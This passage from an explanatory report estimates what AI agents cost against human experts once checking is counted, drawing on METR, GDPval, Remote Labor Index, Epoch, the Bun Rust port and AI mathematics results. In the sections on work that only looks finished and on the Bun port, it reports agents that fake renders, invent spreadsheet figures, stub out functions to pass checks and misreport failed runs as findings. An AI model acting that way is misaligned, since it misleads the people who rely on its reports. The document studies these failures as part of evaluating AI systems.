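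At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of expert work. A decade of such work is about 900 times as long. At METR's human rate, the full $10,000 would have bought 67 hours of work and an improvement of about 4%.

Running the agent 900 times wouldn't close that gap. METR compares the problem to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples faster and more cheaply than people do, but most of those are gone by a second run, and only people can reach the higher ones. The newer models' results kept improving after several thousand dollars of spending, but each doubling of spending added about the same small gain, whereas people in the contest gained roughly twice as much when they worked twice the hours.

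In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, or $7,000 to $9,000 of a $10,000 run. That is more than either contributor had spent on chips for all of his records combined. The agents had 32 chips available throughout and probably wasted much of that capacity. METR expects that a better set-up would achieve the same gains for much less money, but wouldn't greatly increase the speed-up the agents could reach. One contributor told METR that he was limited by ideas, not compute.

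METR also asked the contest's maintainer to judge the ten main changes made by the two best models. He would have accepted seven and praised three of those, including GPT-5.5's rewrite of how training data reach the chips. He judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's worth keeping. He rejected changes that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish. He described most of the accepted changes as adjusting settings, which would be of little use for training other models.

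The horizons depend heavily on how much human work a 1% gain takes:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | In expert hours | GPT-5.5 | In expert hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.8 | $160 | 1 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 22 | $2,300 | 15 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 96 | $9,400 | 63 |

The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, because METR left out time that one contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas, which he estimated at another 500 hours over the year. If those hours are spread over his 18 records, and each record gained 1.6%, the average for the six in the interviews, they add about 17 hours per 1% gain and double the cost to roughly $5,000. The agents' horizons would then fall between the middle and bottom rows. Even the longest figure in the table, 96 hours, is less than 1% of a decade.

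Other features of the test also made the agents look worse than they might elsewhere. Contestants had been improving the program for almost two years, and at least one earlier record came from an AI, so some of the easy improvements had been found before METR started. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, which METR thinks could do better than either alone. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The horizon rose from zero for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, released nine months later, so it could be much higher for the latest models. If agents ever beat people at every budget, the horizon will have no finite value, and METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score instead.

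### What ten years of work adds

METR estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on the whole speedrun up to April 2026. That's less than one expert's working year, but the interviews with two contributors show what people gain by working on a problem for a long time. One spent about 70 hours on his first record, most of it learning the program and the rules. His last took ten minutes, though he said that wasn't typical. For another record, he spent about 20 hours looking at the data and the model's inner workings, mostly following ideas that failed, and then three to five hours tuning the idea that worked. The other contributor had read nearly every paper on one technical question before submitting a fairly small change, and over time he built his own system for running experiments quickly.

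Both became more skilled, but neither felt that they found new improvements faster, because the remaining ideas got harder to find. METR's data are consistent with this, since the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The contributors probably needed everything they had learned just to keep that effort from rising. An agent that started every week with only its first-week skills would find each improvement harder than the last.

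An agent's skills stay fixed because its language model doesn't change while it runs. A developer could train the model further on records of the agent's project, as a person learns from practice, but that adds the cost of training, and someone has to judge which parts of the records are worth learning from. Without this training, the agent can learn only by writing things down and rereading them.

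An agent that writes down its thoughts could recall them better than a human expert could. A decade of thinking, at 606 million tokens, fits easily on a cheap disk, and the agent could reread all of it for about $4,900 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price. No expert can reread ten years of their own thoughts. But the agent could read only one context window's worth at a time, so it would miss a connection between the third window's worth and the four-hundredth unless a note linked them.

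Summaries lose information as well. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes once a week, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a particular lesson. The chance that a lesson from year three is still there in year eight, 250 rewrites later, is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. Keeping every old note avoids the loss, but then the agent has to search for the lesson, and it may not know the lesson exists.

The five-day NanoGPT runs are some of the better evidence on whether agents' later hours build on earlier ones. METR had to prompt the agents to keep going because they often declared the job finished early. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. Opus 4.8 tried dozens more settings after the last change that helped. The contributor who spent 20 hours on failed ideas was at least learning what didn't work, and it isn't clear that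 the agents were.

According to the Russian report, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16. Spread over four agents, 5.7 eight-hour days is about 11 hours each, so most of the growth in agent hours could have happened without any agent working on one problem for weeks.

Long experience also gives people a sense of which problems and methods are worth their time, and for now people do better than AI on tests of this. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25%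 of jobs writing code for running finished models. Staff there said people had come up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ones.

Developers can train a model quickly on work that a computer can grade, such as proofs and programs, because the model gets feedback on thousands of attempts. Feedback on a choice of research direction comes slowly, sometimes only after years, as a single success or failure with many possible causes. Human experts face the same shortage, and most learn from a handful of projects and from older colleagues. Nobody knows how many examples a model would need. One OpenAI researcher still trusts his judgement over the agents', but he doubted that he would keep that advantage for long.

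## Controlled comparisons with paid experts, including the cost of checking

For much paid work, such as a legal memo or a floor plan, only a person can decide whether the result is good enough, and that person's time adds to the cost. Since 2025, several research teams have given AI models and professionals the same paid jobs, and two of the teams also timed the checking.

### The same job, graded blind

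OpenAI created GDPval, the benchmark Cerebras used to time its chips. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report.

The main results cover 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts from the same occupation compared each attempt with the professional's work without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work sometimes included its name. Two experts grading the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so any single verdict is uncertain.

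The raw comparison of time and money strongly favours the models. The professionals estimated that a task took them 404 minutes on average, and other experts checked these estimates. At the median American wage for each occupation, that time is worth $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, taking about four and a half minutes and costing about 76 cents a task. At that rate, it would cost about $2,300 to have GPT-5 do tasks that would take professionals 20,000 hours.

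### Try the model, then fix it yourself

That $2,300 buys work that nobody has checked. OpenAI's software recorded how long experts spent the first time they graded a task, and the average was 109 minutes, or $86 in wages. Patwardhan and colleagues used this to estimate the cost of a simple routine. An expert gives the task to the model, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

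expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's cost, R is the cost of the review, H is the cost of the expert doing the task, and w is the model's win rate, or how often its work beats the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so an average task costs:

- $0.76 for the model;
- $86 for the review;
- 0.61 × $361 = $220 for the tasks the expert has to do anyway.

The total is $307 instead of $361. Trying the model lowers the cost only if w × H is larger than M + R, which here means a win rate above 24%. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have raised the total from $361 to $402, even though its tokens cost about 7 cents a task, a tenth as much as GPT-5's.

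The expert can also ask the model to try again. With up to n attempts,

expected cost = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the cost approaches (M + R) / w, which is the cost of pass with the cost of a human check added to every attempt. For GPT-5, that is about $222.

| GPT-5 on GDPval tasks | Times faster than the expert | Times cheaper than the expert |
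| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's work, unchecked | 90 | 474 |
| One attempt, review, expert redoes failures | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Repeated attempts, each reviewed | 1.39 | 1.63 |

Almost all of the $222 pays for reviews. If GPT-5's tokens were free, the cost would fall by only $2. A higher win rate would help much more:

| Win rate | Cost per accepted task | Times cheaper than the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
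| 39% | $222 | 1.6 |
| 60% | $145 | 2.5 |
| 80% | $108 | 3.3 |
| 100% | $87 | 4.2 |

Even a model that won every comparison would cost $87 a task as long as the buyer kept reviewing its work. Raising the win rate close to 100% may also be expensive. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) found in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that the last gains in accuracy cost the most, although they measured this only for computer vision.

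Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their formula understates the model's advantage in some ways. After a failure, the expert can improve the instructions, and reviews get quicker with practice. They also leave out the cost of reviewing a professional's work, though many employers do review it. If that review cost the same $86, the human's total would be $447, and repeated attempts with GPT-5 would cost half as much.

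Other omissions make the model look better than it is. If GPT-5 always succeeded on the same 39% of tasks, two attempts would cost $360 and the expert would save almost nothing. Reviewers would also miss some mistakes. Other experts examined a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's, and rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. They most often rated the work acceptable but worse than the professional's.

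More recent scores are hard to put into the formula. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up, but that gain doesn't give a win rate without the predecessor's score. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1,861 on another version, GDPval-AA v2, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. The rating uses Elo, a chess system in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time. It compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how often either would beat an expert.

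GDPval's requests are also more complete than most real ones. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to find data and what format to use. In Epoch AI's review of this kind of benchmark, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models with better scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

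### Freelance projects, accepted or rejected whole

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests larger pieces of work. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

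An AI agent gets no credit for partly finishing a project. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

In the first results, from October 2025, Manus did best of the six agents, completing 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Manus mostly succeeded on cheaper projects, which were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Evaluators rated 46% of the agents' work as poor quality and 36% as incomplete. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

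Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Agents tested earlier could spend up to $30 a project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard. The newer models could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could improve it. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, so better models don't explain all of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%.

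Spending the full $150 budget on every project would cost $949 per accepted project at Fable 5's success rate, compared with $633 for the average freelancer. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit so that most projects would finish within it. A buyer could also do better by giving Fable 5 only the work it does well, such as data visualisation, and hiring people for the rest.

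The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took freelancers longer, whereas on GDPval they fell steadily as human time increased. The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that AI can produce some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. This is limited evidence that AI could do a decade of expert thinking, because many of the hours in these projects go into drawing, rendering and editing, and even the longest projects take a tiny fraction of the 20,000 hours in a decade of work.

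### Work that only looks finished

One architecture project asked for photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, then used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture that didn't come from the 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice.

The Center for AI Safety had hoped to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched those of humans on older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. A buyer who relied on the judge to approve work would have accepted more than twice as many projects as the human evaluators did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

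Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, found agents disguising failures in simpler office work. They recorded 48 freelancers and four agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both groups completed, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the two agents with known costs averaged $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'.

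One agent couldn't read the numbers in some scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had received and searched for other versions online. A reviewer could catch the invented numbers only by comparing the spreadsheet with the bills, which would mean redoing much of the original job. Even if the work were always right, using the more expensive agent would save only $22.40 a task, enough to pay a $120-an-hour expert for 11 minutes of checking.

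*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a similar problem in research. Epoch gave six models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the work by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer has to know how the experiment should have worked to catch that error. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met Epoch's standard either.

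Hong, Burnham and Bye also removed the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now automates part of this task in its daily work. The task has a clear goal, and a colleague can judge a simple chart quickly.

### When experts use AI on their own work

In Wang and colleagues' study, freelancers who used AI for individual steps were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to time spent checking and correcting the AI's work. But only about 12 of the 48 sessions used AI, and in only about three did the worker hand over the whole task. The workers who did so also tended to be less skilled at the task, which would have slowed them down anyway.

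METR's 2025 trial is better evidence because it randomized whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The 16 developers had contributed to large open-source projects for about five years on average, and they listed 246 tasks they needed to do. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval, 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

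The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time reading and testing the ones they rejected. They also knew their projects well, so they could often write a change faster than they could explain it to a model. Many experts in the middle of a long project are in the same position. The developers' mistaken estimates are a reason to be careful with the other studies here, since the human times in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come largely from professionals' own reports.

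The trial used models from early 2025, and METR began a larger follow-up later that year. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

The follow-up is hard to interpret, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the measured gain is likely too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. METR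 thought developers had probably become faster than in early 2025 but that its data couldn't show by how much, and it decided to redesign the experiment.

Both trials measured how much AI helps an expert who stays in charge. Even the largest time saving in the follow-up's range, 38%, would cut a decade of the expert's work from 20,000 hours to 12,400, which would still cost about $1.5 million at $120 an hour.

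### How much checking a car's price allows

Suppose the decade consists of 2,500 eight-hour jobs. At $120 an hour, each minute of checking per job adds $5,000 to the total. Eight minutes per job therefore costs as much as the $40,000 car, before the buyer pays for any tokens. The table applies different checking times to these jobs, including the averages from two of the studies.

| Checking time per attempt | Cost if every attempt is right | Cost if half the attempts are right |
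| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 11.4 minutes (Remote Labor Index) | $57,000 | $114,000 |
| 30 minutes | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 109 minutes (GDPval) | $545,000 | $1.09 million |
| 8 hours (doing the job again) | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |

AI work that a person checks will cost at least these amounts, however cheap tokens become. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators were probably quicker because they had a 20-minute limit and a professional's version to compare with, and because most of the AI's work was bad enough to reject quickly. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to disagree more as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced people and giving them more time. Checking could get more expensive for a while as models improve, because subtle mistakes take longer to find than missing files.

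Mathematics is the best case for the claim. If a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement says what she meant, but a short statement takes the same time to read whether the proof took an hour or ten years. A decade of work on one theorem could therefore cost less to check than 2,500 separate memos.

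Code with good tests also takes fairly little work to check, though more than a proof does. A program can pass every test and still be hard for other developers to understand, or fail in an untested situation. The developers in METR's trial had to write code that ran and met their projects' standards for style and documentation. If developers produce code faster than colleagues can review it, unreviewed changes pile up.

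Advice is expensive to check. A client who can't judge a tax opinion has to pay a second adviser, who may need to read the same documents and work through the same rules, and an error may not be found until an audit years later. Strategic advice is even harder to check, because a company that enters a new market sees how that plan turned out but not how the alternatives would have, so even the result is weak evidence about the advice. Research judgement has both problems, which is also why models get so little useful feedback on it in training.

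Clients don't recheck everything their lawyers and accountants tell them. They rely on licences, reputations and the possibility of suing, and they could come to trust AI in a similar way once it had a long enough record on a particular kind of work. Without checks, GPT-5's results on GDPval would imply about 46 catastrophic mistakes in the 2,500 jobs, though a better model should make fewer. An AI company could offer to pay for such mistakes, but it would add the expected cost to its price. If the average catastrophe cost $50,000, 46 of them would cost $2.3 million, nearly as much as hiring the expert.

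## Reports of large jobs with a known time or bill

A programming job from May 2026 is the closest thing to a decade of machine thinking with a published bill. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such errors before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust.

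### A year of programming in 11 days

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves.

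Bun's large existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it worked just as well on the Rust version. Sumner merged the new code when every test passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports. The tests make more than a million checks, and he reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them.

The agents wrote 690 million tokens, slightly more than the 606 million in a decade of thinking at 380 words a minute. They also re-read 72 billion tokens from cache, close to the 61 billion assumed earlier for the agent's decade. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code, or 6,000 hours in total. By that estimate, the agents used about a decade's worth of tokens to do three years of one engineer's work.

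At list prices, the tokens cost around $165,000. The agents also read 5.9 billion tokens of text that wasn't in the cache, nearly ten times the amount in the earlier calculation. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, before any fee for storing text.

The cost of an hour of replaced work depends on Sumner's estimate, which nobody can test without paying three engineers to do the port again:

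| Human time the port replaced | Cost per hour of human work | 20,000 hours at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 hours | $14 | $275,000 |
| 6,000 hours (Sumner's estimate) | $28 | $550,000 |
| 3,000 hours | $55 | $1.1 million |
| 1,375 hours | $120 | $2.4 million |

Even if Sumner overestimated the human time fourfold, the agents cost no more than engineers at $120 an hour would have. If his estimate is right, the agents would do a decade of similar work in about 37 days, and it would cost roughly 14 times as much as the car.

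The bill leaves out Sumner's own time. Twelve-hour days at $120 an hour would add only about $16,000, but he had worked on Bun for five years and knew what a good translation should look like. When the agents were told to make the code compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions for the reviewing agents. kiriz, in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, counted 88 saved changes from Sumner's own computer, about 1% of the total. That count excludes the time he spent reading code and correcting the workflows.

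The tests also missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. One broke because code the program needed was inside a check that Rust removes from released programs, so it ran only during development. The $165,000 excludes everything after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used. Some outside evidence supports his account. He says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked in his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that Bun's developers hadn't yet formally released.

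### A compiler for $20,000

Three months before the port, Carlini, another Anthropic employee, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler with no existing code to translate (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000.

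The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It can also compile several widely used database programs, according to the blogger sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*. But it lacks a part for 16-bit code, one of several limitations that Carlini couldn't get the agents to fix.

At $120 an hour, $20,000 buys 167 hours of an engineer's time, or about four weeks. Few engineers could write a compiler that builds Linux in four weeks, so the agents were probably much cheaper, though their compiler lacks parts that a professional one would need. Carlini's contribution was to write the tests and the software that gave the agents feedback, so that they could work without him, and the bill doesn't include the time he spent on this.

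Willison summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language. Lattner was generally impressed, and thought AI was taking over rewriting and translation while design and long-term care of software were becoming more important. Bun fits that description well. Sumner chose to keep the design unchanged so that his team could still maintain the code, and the agents' job was to reproduce it.

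### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Both software jobs were successes that their developers chose to describe. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark also reports failures. It uses 68 conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, picked them from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. He chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting, and included only those that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

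Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 conjectures. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language Lean, with up to $300 of tokens and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours.

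Epoch also made many less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures and used more than $220,000 of computing. One of the five was Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if no two groups of numbers from the set have the same total. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and their largest number is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

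The cost per solved problem depends heavily on what the count includes:

| What is counted | Spending | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts only | $4,566 | 5 | $913 |
| Benchmark run with the $300 limit | $20,300 | 2 | $10,100 |
| Benchmark run, actual spending | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,400 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

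The third row comes from a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572 of tokens. One attempt solved the 1931 problem for $405, but Epoch left that solution out of the score because it was over budget.

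The first row is the total for 14 successful attempts, since Astra solved some problems more than once. These attempts account for 2% of what Epoch spent. Most of the rest went to problems where retrying didn't help. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. Retrying helped on two problems, each of which Astra solved in one of three attempts.

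No mathematician had solved these problems, so there is no human time for comparison. At $120 an hour, $44,000 buys 367 hours of an expert's time, or about nine weeks. If an expert would have needed longer than that to solve one problem, Astra was cheaper even with all its failures included. That seems likely for problems that specialists have studied for decades. But the longest successful attempt lasted 84 hours, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model could build on its own work for years.

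The results were soon out of date. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone. Many came from a single OpenAI release.

### The cost of OpenAI's solved problems

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems, found by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI put the token cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison took this as the cost per problem, while noze, in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, took it as the total for all ten. If noze is right, each solution cost about $200 on average, or perhaps $400 at Astra's own prices.

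That is close to the $326 average for Epoch's 14 successful attempts, which suggests that OpenAI's figure also covers only successes. Willison pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Epoch's total bill was 48 times the cost of its successful attempts. If OpenAI's ratio were the same, its ten results would have cost nearly $100,000 at Sol prices. OpenAI probably failed less often on some of these problems and more often on others, and nobody outside the company can calculate the real ratio.

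The figure also excludes preparing the manuscripts and translating the arguments into Lean. People at OpenAI did the first with the model's help, and the model then did the second. noze notes that the figure leaves out the cost of training too.

OpenAI was more open about failures in its October release. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the resulting papers into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372. The average result took three hours of the computing behind a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000.

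If the unsolved problems used as much computing on average as the solved ones, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 results, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each one OpenAI considers fully solved.

An earlier project gives a similar figure. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Ruiz and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per statement tried, each solution cost about $11,800. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the problems as unambiguously solved, which would raise the cost per solution to about $26,500. Nobody chose these statements for their importance, so they were probably easier than Bloom's 68.

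The hardest problems can cost far more. OpenAI said in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion with a $1 million prize. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the time as 88 hours. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or 44 decades of work at 20,000 hours per decade. This would cost about $47 million at the roughly $53 an hour estimated earlier for OpenAI's research agents. The true figure could be much lower if many agents were idle or ran on cheap internal capacity.

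### Checking the proofs

Mathematicians had reason to distrust such announcements. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions that were already published. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

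A Lean proof rules out many errors, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, and that nobody had yet done this check. It is quick for some results. The most striking one concerns the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition.

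Results without a full formal proof need much more work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument, and revised 14 others. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the harder case of the Yang–Mills problem in physics, where OpenAI claims to have proved part of the prize problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

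The Navier–Stokes proof came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the result probably stands, but a reader can't use the paper to understand what the computer checked. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Formal proofs can also be expensive to write, even though they are cheap to check. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. Epoch's benchmark may therefore understate how well models do mathematics, since a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while formalising it.

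Other mathematicians still have to understand a verified proof before they can use its ideas. Bloom has written informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he and Adamczewski describe them as placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. None of the prices above include that work.

### When nobody can write the test

Open-ended research has no test suite or Lean statement to check results against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

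Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers may have been hard to please because they were judging rival answers to their own questions, but they were also the people best able to tell whether those answers were good. The rejected work took hours of running time and produced working code and a finished result, so it would have looked productive on a bill. Similarly, agents in the NanoGPT runs kept making changes long after they had stopped making progress.

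The successful jobs had goals that somebody could state in advance and checks that cost little to repeat. Sumner's agents could run Bun's tests after every change, Carlini's could compile Linux, and Astra could keep submitting proofs to Lean until one passed. The checks showed the agents which attempts had failed, so they could keep working for days without human direction.

People had prepared most of those goals and checks beforehand, and none of the bills include the cost of that work. Bun's developers had written its tests over several years. Erdős had thought of the conjectures, other mathematicians had shown which ones were worth solving, and Bloom had chosen 68 of them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. A decade of expert thinking usually includes this kind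 of work, so the price of solving stated problems covers only part of what the expert does.

The software cases are harder to generalise from than the mathematics because failures may go unreported. Sumner didn't expect the port to work when he started. Other teams may have tried similar ports and given up, with less reason to publish their bills. Counting those failures, the average cost per successful port could be several times his $165,000.

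Sumner's port also replaced less engineering work than the estimate of three years suggests, because Bun's team would never have stopped other development for a year to do it by hand. He says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the memory bugs one at a time.

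## Economic theory: when cheap thinking replaces experts

Suppose that an AI can do an expert's eight-hour job for $40 of tokens, and the expert would charge $960. The buyer still has to pay for checking and for any mistakes that get through. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, add the expected cost of failures to what each side charges, and in their model an organisation replaces a person only when the AI's total is lower. With checking included, the rule for one job is

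tokens + checking + (AI's mistake rate × cost of a mistake) < expert's fee + (expert's mistake rate × cost of a mistake).

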